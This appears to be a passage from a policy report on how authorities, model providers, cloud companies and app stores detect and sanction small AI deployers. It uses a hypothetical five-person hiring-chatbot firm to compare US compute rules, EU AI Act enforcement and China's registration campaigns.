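Privacy is a good reason to keep the reports short. A job applicant may mention an illness or a pregnancy to the chatbot without knowing that Anthropic processes her answers. Passing the transcript to a government office would intrude on her privacy more than having software scan it for abuse. A report that contains only facts about the firm avoids most of this problem. Businesses also care about what providers keep. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions "data retention issues" with Anthropic's Fable model in explaining the company's weak third quarter. But if a provider deletes conversations quickly, neither the authority nor the accused firm can use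 them later as evidence.

A firm can avoid a provider's monitoring and bans by moving to another provider or by running an open-weight model that no provider monitors. EconoTimes reports Anthropic's warning that banned customers may return through replacement accounts. Providers could make switching harder by sharing lists of banned customers, but a company like Belo might then lose access to every major model because of one provider's mistake. Sharing these lists would be reckless without a much better way to correct errors.

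### Appeal rights and the EU's Digital Services Act

In the letter that Meduza quotes, the provider told the user that he had violated the Usage Policy but not how. Without that detail, a customer can only insist that it did nothing wrong. Providers have a reason to be vague, because a spammer who learns exactly what triggered a ban will avoid it next time.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users stronger rights where it applies. It regulates online intermediaries such as web hosts, marketplaces and social networks. A hosting service, meaning one that stores content for its users, must give specific reasons when it suspends an account over illegal content or a breach of its terms, including the facts it relied on, the rule it applied and whether it used automated means. Online platforms, which also distribute their users' content to the public, must accept complaints about these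 decisions free of charge for at least six months and can't leave the outcome to software alone. A user who is still dissatisfied can go to a certified body outside the company. The DSA also requires regular public reports that include indicators of how accurate a service's automated moderation is. Anthropic's ban totals lack this information. The smallest companies are exempt from some of these duties.

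Anthropic considers only some aspects of Claude.ai, its chat service, to fall under the DSA, and its report for May to December 2025 covers only those. The hiring firm uses the API, so if Anthropic closed its account, the firm would probably have to rely on its contract and the appeal form. A person who loses a covered feature of a chat service may therefore have better appeal rights than a company that loses its only product.

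A law that makes providers report their customers could also close this gap. Before suspending a business that has proved its identity, a provider would have to name the rule at issue, show examples of the flagged requests and allow a few days for a reply, except in an emergency. The worry that this would help spammers is much weaker for a firm that has handed over its registration number and its director's passport. If one in 100 bans involved a business, spending an hour on each would have required 114 people in the first half of 2026. Anthropic could afford that, since its revenue in the following quarter was almost $17 billion.

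## What cloud companies can learn from computing use

A firm that loses its account with a model provider can download an open-weight model and run it on chips rented from a cloud company. The cloud company doesn't normally read the model's conversations, but it knows who pays for the chips, what type they are and how long they run. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report large AI training runs.

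### The American proposal and what followed

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposes requiring American companies that rent out servers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, keep records, and make their foreign resellers do the same. The bureau explained that foreign hackers rent American servers, use them for an attack and quickly move to new ones, and that resellers may not know who their customers are.

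A cloud company would also have to file a report if it knew that a transaction could let a foreign person train a large AI model that could help in cyberattacks. The report would name the customer and describe the training run. The proposal gave no number for "large" and left the Secretary of Commerce to publish the technical conditions. Executive Order 14110, the basis for this duty, set an initial threshold of 10^26 operations, each a single addition or multiplication.

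The identification duty had no minimum size, so it would have covered a foreign deployer that rented one cheap server. It also reached well beyond AI. Slack, Duffy and colleagues note in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the definition included proxy services and domain name services. But neither duty applied to American customers, so a hiring firm in Ohio would have remained as anonymous as before. Some commenters on an earlier outline doubted that identity checks would stop skilled criminals.

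President Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025. The identification duty rested mainly on a separate 2021 order, but the Commerce Department had not adopted that part either, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a database entry based on a March 2025 copy.

A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that since 2009 the US had not treated renting out computing power as an export, so a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it wasn't allowed to buy. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives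 the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, is rated at about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold.

To comply, a data centre has to know who ultimately owns its large customers. This is a form of customer identification, but it misses five-person firms because they don't rent 760 chips. The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Like the data-centre rule, the bill is aimed at foreign adversaries.

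### What a cloud company records

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists what cloud companies already know about their customers, based on interviews with six companies and the privacy policies of several. The middle column applies that list to a hiring firm that rents one chip.

| Kind of record | Example | Does the cloud company have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | Company name, billing address, card, internet addresses used to log in | Yes, but the customer may have lied |
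| Billing | One H100 for 720 hours in March | Yes, and the customer can hardly falsify it |
| Power use and network traffic | Busy on weekdays, with many short messages to and from the internet | Yes |
| Activity inside the chip | Share of the chip's processors and memory in use | Some companies collect it |
| Code and data | The model, the interview questions, the applicants' CVs | No |

Cloud companies avoid inspecting code and data because customers wouldn't otherwise trust them with confidential work. Some newer chips can run a program in a sealed area and certify facts about it, which might one day let a customer prove which model it runs without showing anyone the model. Heim and colleagues found that nobody had fully tested this in commercial use.

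A cloud company can work out an upper limit on a customer's computing from the bill alone, by multiplying the number of chips by their maximum speed, the hours rented, and the share of that speed that programs reach in practice. Heim and colleagues calculate that a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days. A customer that rented 100 H100s for a month can't have done nearly that much computing, so the company can rule out a training run of that size for almost all its customers.

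Power use and network traffic can indicate what kind of work the chips are doing. Large-scale training keeps thousands of chips steadily busy, and they exchange a lot of data with each other but little with the internet. Inference, which means running a finished model for its users, produces a stream of requests and answers. In earlier research, software used such signals to sort AI workloads by type with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warned that real data centres are messier than the experiments, and that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each false positive went to a regulator.

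Newer tests have done better. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took nine routine readings, such as temperature and power, once a second on nine models of Nvidia chip. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and a false positive rate of 3.06%. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single chip. They separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings, but have not yet shown that this works on other chips.

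Most flags could still be wrong if training jobs are rare. If they made up 1,000 of a cloud company's 100,000 jobs, a false positive rate of 3.06% would make three-quarters of the flags wrong, even if the software caught every training job. The company could probably reduce that share by combining many readings over a long job. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as the techniques converge.

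For small deployers, though, the main problem is that even a correct flag shows only that a customer trained a model, which is legal. The chip's power use doesn't show whether the model scores job applicants or suggests recipes, let alone whether its scores are biased against women.

### Two million times below the threshold

Laws that use computing thresholds mostly count the operations used to train a model. A common estimate is:

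operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change.

Suppose the hiring firm downloads an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters and fine-tunes it, meaning that it trains the model further on its own examples. It uses 100 million tokens of past interviews and adjusts every parameter:

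6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^8) = 4.8 × 10^18 operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, about two million times as many as the firm's job. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10^26, about 21 million times as many as the job. At the speed implied by Heim and colleagues' estimate, the job would take about six hours on one H100, or less than 50 minutes on a rented server with eight.

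As their designers intended, these thresholds pick out the few companies whose models might have dangerous new abilities. Heim and colleagues left small customers out of their scheme to spare them the burden. But a hiring tool's bias depends on its data and on how employers use it, so a small model can discriminate as easily as a large one.

Many small deployers also train no models. A firm that writes instructions for someone else's model uses no training compute, so no training threshold, however low, would cover it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU's threshold, the revoked American one and Britain's voluntary approach, and finds that none attaches any duty to inference. Ansari argues that this matters for powerful systems too, because developers can now get more out of a model by letting it reason for longer or connecting it to tools.

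To catch the hiring firm's fine-tuning, a legislature would have to lower the threshold below 4.8 × 10^18 operations, which a good gaming card can perform in about a day. A threshold that low would also cover student projects and hobbyists. If the law counted all computing because the cloud company couldn't reliably identify training, it would cover animation studios and weather forecasters too.

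It would even include ordinary use of the chatbot. Inference takes about two operations per parameter per token. If the chatbot processes 6,000 tokens in each of 50,000 interviews a month, that is 300 million tokens, which takes 2 × (8 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8), or 4.8 × 10^18 operations. One month of interviews therefore uses as much computing as the fine-tuning did.

A compromise threshold of 10^21 would still be about 200 times too high to catch the hiring firm, but it would apply to a university laboratory that spent $4,000 on rented chips, assuming a price of $3 per chip-hour. The authority would receive many reports about research and few about hiring.

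### A model on the firm's own machine

The hiring firm could also buy a computer and put it in the office. A compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter model needs about 4 gigabytes of memory, so it fits on a gaming card. Handling 300 million tokens a month means averaging about 115 a second, which one such card can do. No model provider would then see the interviews, and no cloud company would have a record of the computing.

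Ansari treats this as a limit on his whole survey. He examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI models, and found that 15 of them build on technology that companies already sell. But he rated the methods for large commercial providers, and those that depend on a provider are less effective when a customer runs the model at home.

Stricter monitoring could make this gap larger. If model providers ban customers by mistake or report them to the government, a machine that costs a few thousand dollars starts to look worth buying. Honest firms might buy one to protect their business, and firms with something to hide would have even more reason to. An authority that relied only on providers and cloud companies could therefore miss some of the deployers it most needed to find.

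But the firm still has to market and sell its product to employers, so it needs a website, a domain name and a way to take payments. Critics had reason to call the broad definition in the 2024 proposal excessive, but it would have required identity checks for some of these services. A domain name seller knows nothing about AI models, but it may hold the only verified name for a firm that runs its own model.

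### Finding out who runs a harmful service

Computing records are more useful to an authority that already has a suspect. Suppose applicants complain about an interview website that asks women whether they are pregnant and gives no company name. An official can look up the server's internet address, which usually reveals the company hosting the site. With a legal order, the official can then ask that company for the customer's name, billing address, payment details and login history.

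Heim and colleagues list this kind of tracing among the main purposes of record keeping. The cloud company only has to keep records, most of which it already has, and it can withhold the details until an investigator has legal grounds to request them. Because each request starts with a specific suspicion, the authority also avoids thousands of false alarms about innocent firms.

The trail can still end at a false name, a stolen card, or a reseller that never asked who its customer was. Identity checks would help, but a cloud company would have to check all its customers in advance so that an authority could trace the few who later cause harm. Checking business registration numbers against a public register would be an easier start, though it would miss people who sign up as individuals.

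Officials can also use billing records to check what a firm tells the authority. If the hiring firm says it shut down its chatbot in May, but the cloud company charged it for using the same chip around the clock in June, an official has good reason to ask what the chip was doing. If the charges did stop in May, the records prove less, because the firm may have moved the chatbot to another cloud company or to its own office.

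Heim and colleagues also suggest that cloud companies ask large customers to declare what they will use their chips for. Small customers could make the same declaration in a minute, and an authority could use the answers to find firms that say they work in recruitment. But a cloud company would have to trust the answers, while a model provider can compare them with the instructions it receives.

A cloud company can easily cut off a customer's account, but it generally can't switch off one model within the account without looking at the customer's code or data. If the hiring firm runs its website, payroll and chatbot from the same account, suspending that account would stop all three. An authority should therefore order the firm to stop the chatbot, and involve the cloud company only if the firm refuses or nobody can find it.

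## The European Union and China: authorities facing thousands of AI products

In June 2026, six of the European Union's 27 member states had not yet appointed any authority to enforce the AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the law. Around the same time, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), reported acting against more than 14,000 AI products.

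### Who supervises a small deployer in Europe

National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems under the Act, much as similar bodies check toys and lifts. The AI Office in Brussels supervises general-purpose models. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, also gives the AI Office sole charge of systems built by the maker of their underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and of AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities still supervise such systems in some sectors.

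The five-person hiring firm uses another company's model, so it answers to a national authority, as do the employers that buy its chatbot. If an employer uses ChatGPT directly, the AI Office supervises OpenAI, while a national authority supervises the employer. If the national authority suspects that the fault lies in ChatGPT, it can ask the AI Office to look into it, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

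### What the Act requires in December 2026

The Omnibus postponed the duties that matter most for the hiring chatbot, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Avoid eight banned practices, such as social scoring and reading emotions at work | February 2025 |
| Tell people that they are talking to an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale |
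| Avoid a ninth banned practice, generating sexual images without consent or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Meet the high-risk requirements for uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Meet the high-risk requirements for AI in regulated products such as lifts | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists the bans. Firms must also help their staff understand AI, a duty that the Omnibus softened. For now, the hiring firm has to tell applicants that they are talking to software and mark the text the software generates. The AI Act does not yet require the firm to check its data for bias or document how the chatbot works, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

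The duties already in force are fairly easy to check automatically. A program can open a chat and see whether the product identifies itself as AI, or generate a sample and look for the mark. It has to generate the sample itself, because unmarked text found online may have been written by a person. The maximum fine for breaking these transparency rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. For small firms, the maximum is the lower of the two, which is €18,000 for a company with sales of €600,000.

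The high-risk rules also won't cover many products at first. A system on sale before 2 December 2027 has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If the hiring firm launches in November 2027, it can keep selling the same chatbot without meeting the requirements, while a competitor that launches a month later must meet all of them. An authority can't tell from the two websites when each product first went on sale. It is also unclear whether an update to the underlying language model, which the firm doesn't control, would count as a significant change.

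### Relief for smaller firms

Some of the Omnibus's help for small firms could also make them easier to check with software. The Commission must design a simplified form for technical documentation, which small and medium-sized firms must use if they want to simplify theirs. This option now extends to "small mid-caps", companies just above the usual size limit. A program can compare thousands of standard forms much more easily than documents that each firm has organized its own way, though it still can't verify the answers.

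Small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies can now run a simplified quality management system, an option previously limited to those with fewer than ten staff. The hiring firm therefore won't lose this option by employing a tenth person. The Omnibus also allows more firms to process sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, when they strictly need it to find and correct bias. That could reduce the kind of problem seen in New York's bias audits, where data on many applicants' race or sex was missing.

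A small firm also needs information from the company whose model it uses. The Act requires both companies to set out in a written agreement what information and technical access the supplier will provide. The Omnibus adds a fine for breaking this requirement, which gives a five-person firm slightly more leverage over a supplier the size of Anthropic.

Lawmakers rejected the Commission's proposal to drop registration for systems that fall in a high-risk area but qualify for an exemption. Firms must still register these systems, but they no longer have to summarize why the exemption applies or list the countries where the product is on sale. The summary was probably the most useful part for an authority trying to find false exemption claims. Firms must still write down their reasons, and officials can request them, but officials must first decide which firms to ask.

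### Testing a product under a false name

European authorities have good legal powers for automated checks. *Article 74*, the European Commission's current text of the AI Act's main enforcement article, lets them carry out some inspections remotely and obtain the documents and datasets behind a high-risk system, through an API where appropriate. To see source code, they have to show that they need it and that other tests weren't enough.

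Many of these powers come from Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product checks. It lets authorities buy products under a false identity, and the AI Act lets them do so remotely. An official could therefore open an account as an invented employer and test the hiring chatbot without warning its makers, making it much harder for them to behave well only during inspections. Authorities can also require information about who owns a website.

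But none of this gives an authority a list of firms. Registration will provide a partial list once the high-risk rules apply. Until then, an authority has to search for products itself or wait for complaints. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* calls complaints from individuals essential to effective enforcement. Relying on them is worrying because people in New York rarely complained about software they couldn't see.

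### What Europe's product-safety crawlers find

European authorities already use web crawlers to look for dangerous goods. The Danish Safety Technology Authority describes how one of them, SAFE, works. When an authority finds a dangerous product, such as a toy with a loose battery, it posts an alert with pictures and a description in an EU database. Each week SAFE searches the internet for the alert's sentences and images. It then gives the participating authorities a list of likely matches and learns from their corrections.

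The European Commission runs a similar tool, the eSurveillance Webcrawler, which has scanned websites since 2022, according to Eunews. In 2025 it scanned more than 1.6 million websites and found over 20,800 offers of products already listed in Safety Gate, the EU's alert system, according to the toy fair organizer Spielwarenmesse. Those offers were on at most about 1.3% of the sites scanned, so searching by hand would have been impractical. For 2024, the European Consumer Centre Spain reports more than 5,300 potentially non-compliant shops. Because the 2025 total is for offers rather than shops, the increase doesn't show that the crawler improved. Neither figure comes with an error rate.

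Dangerous products can return to the market after authorities find them. EU Reporter's *EU product safety rules* describes a coordinated check of childcare products in which authorities found that some reappeared after a takedown order. A weekly crawler is well suited to catching these because it can repeat the same search at almost no cost.

The crawlers, like hash-matching tools, only have to find copies of something that somebody has already judged dangerous. An AI authority could use this method against an app that makes fake nude pictures and keeps returning under new names, because the developer may reuse its screenshots and advertising. The method wouldn't find a hiring chatbot that no official had examined.

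### Forty-one authorities or two thousand

Estimates of how many bodies will enforce the Act vary widely. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) counts 41 market surveillance authorities across the 27 EU members, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The law firm CMS counts around 2,000 in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, because it includes every body that checks products that might contain AI, such as a regional inspectorate in Madeira. The smaller count is a better guide to which authorities might inspect a hiring chatbot.

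If the 7,425 companies in the Commission's estimate of high-risk developers were divided evenly among 41 authorities, each authority would supervise about 180. A modest team could supervise that many, but the estimate leaves out microenterprises such as the hiring firm.

Many member states also missed the August 2025 deadline for appointing their authorities. By June 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted nine that had appointed both kinds the Act requires and 12 that had done part of the work or announced plans. These counts leave out staff numbers, which matter more than the number of authorities. Ireland, for example, gave the job to 15 existing bodies, which may have added AI to their other duties without hiring anyone new.

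Few of the AI Office's staff will deal with small firms. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that its evaluation unit has 36 people. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reports that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The office also opened a complaint tool, but only for systems it supervises. A job applicant who wanted to complain about a hiring chatbot would have to find the right national authority. 高 notes that by March 2026 only eight countries had told the Commission which national body was the contact point.

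No penalty against a small deployer under the Act appears to have been made public by early December 2026. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) suggests that enforcement is starting with the largest developers. That is a sensible place for the AI Office to start, and many of the duties on small firms are new or postponed. But there is not yet evidence from Europe about how well its powers work against the many small deployers.

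### Ten working days to reply

Under Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, a European firm has a right to be heard before an authority acts against it, with at least ten working days to respond to a proposed measure. The authority must state the exact grounds for its decision and tell the firm how to appeal and by when. In an urgent case the authority can act first, but it must then hear the firm as soon as possible and promptly review the decision. The AI Act extends these rights from makers and sellers of products to deployers.

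This fixes some of the worst faults of Robodebt and of model providers' bans, whose targets often couldn't find out what they had done wrong. Suppose software tests the hiring chatbot and reports that it asks women about pregnancy. Before the authority can order the firm to withdraw it, the firm has two weeks to read the evidence, rerun the questions and point out, for instance, that the test used an old version.

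Hearing from flagged firms also takes a manageable amount of staff time. The hypothetical tool described earlier produced 6,800 flags. If every flagged firm replied and each reply took an hour to read, the reading would occupy three or four supervisors for a year. The replies could resolve many of the 4,900 wrong flags without a full investigation.

Article 18 helps less once the authority has decided. Appeals go through national courts, and a small firm may run out of savings before they rule. The Omnibus spells out further rights for companies under the AI Office, which receive preliminary findings, can see most of the case file, and can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce a fine. The AI Office must also publish its decisions, so other companies can learn how it interprets the law. Small deployers mostly depend on whatever their own country adds to Article 18.

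The AI Office can charge a company that broke the rules for the full cost of investigating it, and Regulation 2019/1020 lets member states give their authorities the same power. A manual assessment at the €7,500 cited earlier could be a large part of a small firm's total bill. But fines from the AI Office go into the general EU budget, so the Office has no incentive to fine companies to pay its own staff.

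### China's registration numbers

China built its registers first. Since March 2022, services that recommend content and could influence public opinion or mobilize people have had to file their algorithms with the regulator and carry out a security assessment, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a guide by lawyers at the firm Han Kun. A similar filing duty for software that generates voices, images or text followed in January 2023. Generative AI services that could influence opinion now have a separate registration process.

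That process has a lighter route for deployers. An app that calls an already filed model through an API registers with a local office, while a service that runs its own model normally completes a national filing. At the end of 2025 there were 748 filed services and 435 registered apps, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026, filed services had risen to 1,245 and registered apps had more than doubled to 955, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

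An app must also display the name and number of the filed model it uses, or its own registration details, where users can see them. An official can then see which company supplies the model behind a small product, whereas a European authority would have to ask. A crawler can also read the number on the product's page and look it up in the register, which would expose an invented number or one that belongs to somebody else.

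The register covers only a small part of the industry. MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* reports that 55,000 new generative AI companies were founded in those six months. The register lists 2,200 services and apps, equal to 4% of that number. But many of the companies may have no product yet or may sell only to businesses, and the duty to register depends on a vague test of influence over public opinion. A tool that scores job applicants for employers might well fall outside it. An official who finds no registration number therefore can't tell whether the company is breaking the rule or is exempt, which is the same null compliance problem the researchers in New York faced.

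### Fourteen thousand products in ten weeks

The CAC combines registration with periodic campaigns. On 30 April 2026, it announced a four-month campaign to check large models' registration and safety review, as well as harmful content, according to *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) by Xinhua, the state news agency. Most of the figures below are the regulator's own.

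| Campaign | AI products acted against | Accounts acted against |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | Over 3,500 | Over 3,700 |
| 2026, first phase (reported 6 July) | Over 14,000 | Over 26,000 |
| 2026, second phase (reported 2 September) | Over 2,400 | Over 49,000 |

The 2025 figures come from Jiang's *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products* (2025), and the others from Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* and *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (both 2026). The first phase of the 2026 campaign dealt mainly with missing registrations, weak filters, poisoned training data and missing labels. The second dealt with content people made with AI, such as false news, impersonations and material harmful to children. That may explain why the number of products fell while the number of accounts rose.

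The 14,000 include websites, apps and "agents", so they do not represent 14,000 companies. An agent can be a chatbot that a user set up in minutes on someone else's platform, like the custom GPTs in OpenAI's store. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reports that about 2,700 agents were removed in Shanghai alone. If the two counts use the same definition, that was about three-quarters of the agents removed nationally in 2025. A few platforms removing agents from their catalogues could produce most of such a figure.

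The CAC also doesn't explain what "acting against" a product meant in each case. At ten hours per product, 14,000 products would have occupied about 350 officials full time for the ten weeks. Officials probably spent far less time on most cases, or the platforms did the work.

### Patrols, reports and app stores

Officials found violations in several ways. The CAC opened a section of its reporting site for complaints about AI. Beijing's office combined those complaints with regular patrols, technical screening and checks by the platforms themselves. Guangdong's office searched with software, had people review the results, and then visited or summoned companies. The reports don't break down cases by source, so outsiders can't tell how much the software contributed.

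App stores do some of the regulator's work before a product reaches the public. Huawei's store began checking generative AI registrations and content labels. In the second phase, Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo set stricter entry rules for developers and retested samples of the apps already in their stores. Model makers took part too. Zhipu, for example, built a second review for conversations in which a user's intention changes over several messages.

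An app store is well placed to do this because every developer must go through it. It has a record of the developer's account, can test the app, and can refuse it before anyone complains. Officials can also search a store directly. The OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025), an incident database entry, describes checks in one Chinese store that found, within a month, 35 apps collecting personal data illegally. Some of these were leading chatbots, so such checks are useful against larger firms too.

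A store also has an incentive to be too strict, because it may get into trouble with the regulator for admitting an illegal app but loses very little by wrongly rejecting a small developer. A firm whose hiring tool doesn't need registration might find it quicker to register anyway than to argue with Huawei.

### What a wrongly removed firm can do in China

Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, officials must tell a company the facts and legal basis of a proposed penalty and listen to its defence. The company can request a hearing before the heaviest penalties, such as a large fine or closure. Once penalised, it can normally ask for an administrative review within 60 days or sue within six months. In the second phase of the campaign, the CAC reserved warnings, fines, removal and closure for AI products whose operators refused to correct violations. This suggests that many operators had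 a chance to fix problems before being penalised.

These rights help less when a platform removes the product. The platform may have acted on an official instruction, but the firm sees only a message from the app store. The firm may have no official decision to appeal, and has to use the store's own complaints process, much as Belo had to rely on Anthropic's. Review is also less independent than in Europe, because the CAC is an office of the Communist Party as well as of the state, and the Party leads the courts.

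The CAC's campaign reports don't mention any appeals, reversals or mistakes. The CAC partly hides the names of its example products, so outsiders can't easily check even those. Michigan's error rate became known only because the state rechecked its findings, and the CAC's reports describe no similar check.

Such broad rules also make it hard to define a mistake. The CAC punished accounts that used AI to sexualize public figures or invent disasters, which many governments would want to stop. It also punished some for rewriting classic novels such as *Journey to the West* with absurd plots. The numbers, scans and app-store checks that help authorities find dangerous products quickly can also help them remove satire and political criticism just as quickly.

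### The same chatbot in Europe and China

If the five-person firm started selling its hiring chatbot in Europe in December 2026 without telling any authority, this would be mostly legal, because the high-risk duties would not apply for another year. An official who searched for hiring software could find the firm's website and test the chatbot under a false name, but there is little sign yet that national authorities do this routinely. A job applicant's complaint is more likely to start a case.

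In China, an app store might stop the product on its first day and ask for a registration number. The store wouldn't see a product sold only through a website, but websites hosted in mainland China need a separate registration that links them to a verified owner, so officials could probably identify the firm faster than their European counterparts. Officials in China and Europe wouldn't learn from these checks whether the chatbot gives women lower scores, so somebody would have to test it for that.

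China also acts much faster. The first phase of its campaign dealt with about 200 products a day. A European authority normally can't impose a measure on a single firm in less than two weeks, and it usually needs longer to prepare the case. Two weeks is too long when an app makes sexual images of schoolchildren, which is why Article 18 has an exception for emergencies. If a hiring firm is missing a document, waiting does applicants little harm, and a mistaken removal could put the firm out of business.

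Europe could copy the registration check without the sudden removals. From December 2027, the law could require app stores to ask the developer of any app advertised as scoring job applicants for an EU database number. A developer without a number would have ten working days to supply one or explain why it doesn't need one, and an official would decide disputed cases. A mistaken request would take the developer about an hour to resolve. The check would still miss products that firms sell only through their own websites, as the hiring chatbot's makers might well do.

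## Comparing the cases: what becomes cheaper and what does not

The table below sets the nine cases side by side, counting the welfare schemes in Australia, Michigan and Britain as one.

| Case | Where the data come from | What the software does | Who reviews | Known errors | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York hiring law | Employers' published audits, complaints | Almost nothing so far | City officials | City found 1 problem at 32 companies; state auditors found at least 17 potential ones | The city must show that the law covers the employer's tool |
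| US tax matching | Employers and banks | Compares their reports with tax returns | Examiners, before a notice goes out | Examiners cleared 14% of selected cases in 2013; share of wrong notices unknown | The taxpayer must support her figures, and can go to court before paying |
| Welfare schemes | Employers' totals, travel records | Flagged people; in Australia and Michigan it also decided cases | Often nobody until the person objected | 93% of one group of Michigan's automatic findings overturned | Recipients had to disprove the claim |
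| UK financial regulator | Websites, firms' returns | Picks out suspicious sites | Supervisors | About 43% of reviews led to a warning; misses unknown | The regulator must justify its action |
| Automated audits | Test conversations, firms' documents | Asks questions and judges the answers | Researchers, on a sample | Five judges wrongly flagged 2% to 45% of good replies and missed 0% to 30% of bad ones | An authority would have to prove a violation separately |
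| Model providers | Customers' requests | Flags, blocks and probably bans | Provider's staff, in some cases | 10.6% of appeals succeeded in early 2026; share of wrong bans unknown | The customer must persuade the provider |
| Cloud companies | Bills, chip readings | Separates training from other work | Nobody routinely | 3% false positives in one test | Investigators need legal grounds to get a name |
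| European Union | Complaints, web crawlers, later a register | Finds copies of known dangerous goods | National authorities | None published | The authority must give exact grounds and hear the firm |
| China | Registers, app stores, complaints | Screens products | Officials and platforms | None published | The firm must often satisfy an app store |

The simplest software was among the most useful. Tax matching and the EU's product crawlers check whether two records agree, which rarely requires anyone to interpret a law. Problems arose when officials or software inferred something that no record contained, such as a fortnight's pay from a yearly total or emigration from a missing return flight.

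Michigan and New York have error figures because somebody rechecked the cases. Nobody has published a similar check of Anthropic's bans or China's removals, so the gaps in the error column don't mean that those systems make fewer mistakes.

In several of these systems, the accused party is asked for evidence, but the timing differs. An American taxpayer can contest a proposed bill before paying it. Many Robodebt recipients lost their tax refunds first, and a company that Anthropic bans has to appeal without access to its account. An organisation that can act first spends less on review, while the accused party bears the losses from its mistakes.

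### Cheap checks and expensive remedies

The cost of checking has fallen the most. A manual assessment of one AI system can cost up to €7,500, while a language model can compare a firm's description with several laws for about $3. The cheaper check covers much less, but an authority could afford to run it on every firm it knows about. Finding firms has become cheap only where someone, such as an app store or a model provider, already has a list of them.

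Review still takes an official's time. For almost two years, Michigan let software make fraud findings without that review, and it later had to recheck tens of thousands of them.

Remedies are expensive as well. Georgetown Law's *Rebooting Administrative Enforcement for the Information Economy* (2026) argues that US federal agencies can't see enough of how companies operate to police opaque software. It proposes a board to produce forensic evidence ready for trial, and a bureau to help agencies write and enforce orders that require a company to redesign its product.

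For the hiring chatbot, "stop discriminating" would be a poor redesign order because nobody could test compliance directly. A much better order would require paired applications that differ only in sex to receive average scores within one point of each other. Software could then cheaply retest the chatbot after every update. But an official would still have to decide that one point was the right margin, and defend that choice if the firm objected.

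### Firms that redesign the violation

In a simple inspection game, an auditor looks for faults and a company decides how many to leave. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an example in which the auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and recognizes a faulty control 80% of the time when checking it. The auditor therefore has a 32% chance of finding a given fault in one year and a 69% chance over three. In a related model, the company complies if compliance costs less than the cost of being caught multiplied by the chance of being caught.

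Real companies can also respond after an authority catches them. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models this as a sequence of choices. The regulator commits to a detection technology, and then the firm decides whether to break the rule. If the regulator detects and punishes the violation, the firm can stop or pay to redesign the violation so that the regulator has to detect it again. Penalties have an upper limit.

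The model has three equilibria, or stable patterns of behaviour. In full compliance, the firm never offends. In "harm until recognition", it offends until the regulator recognises the violation, then stops. In persistent redesign, it changes the violation every time and keeps offending.

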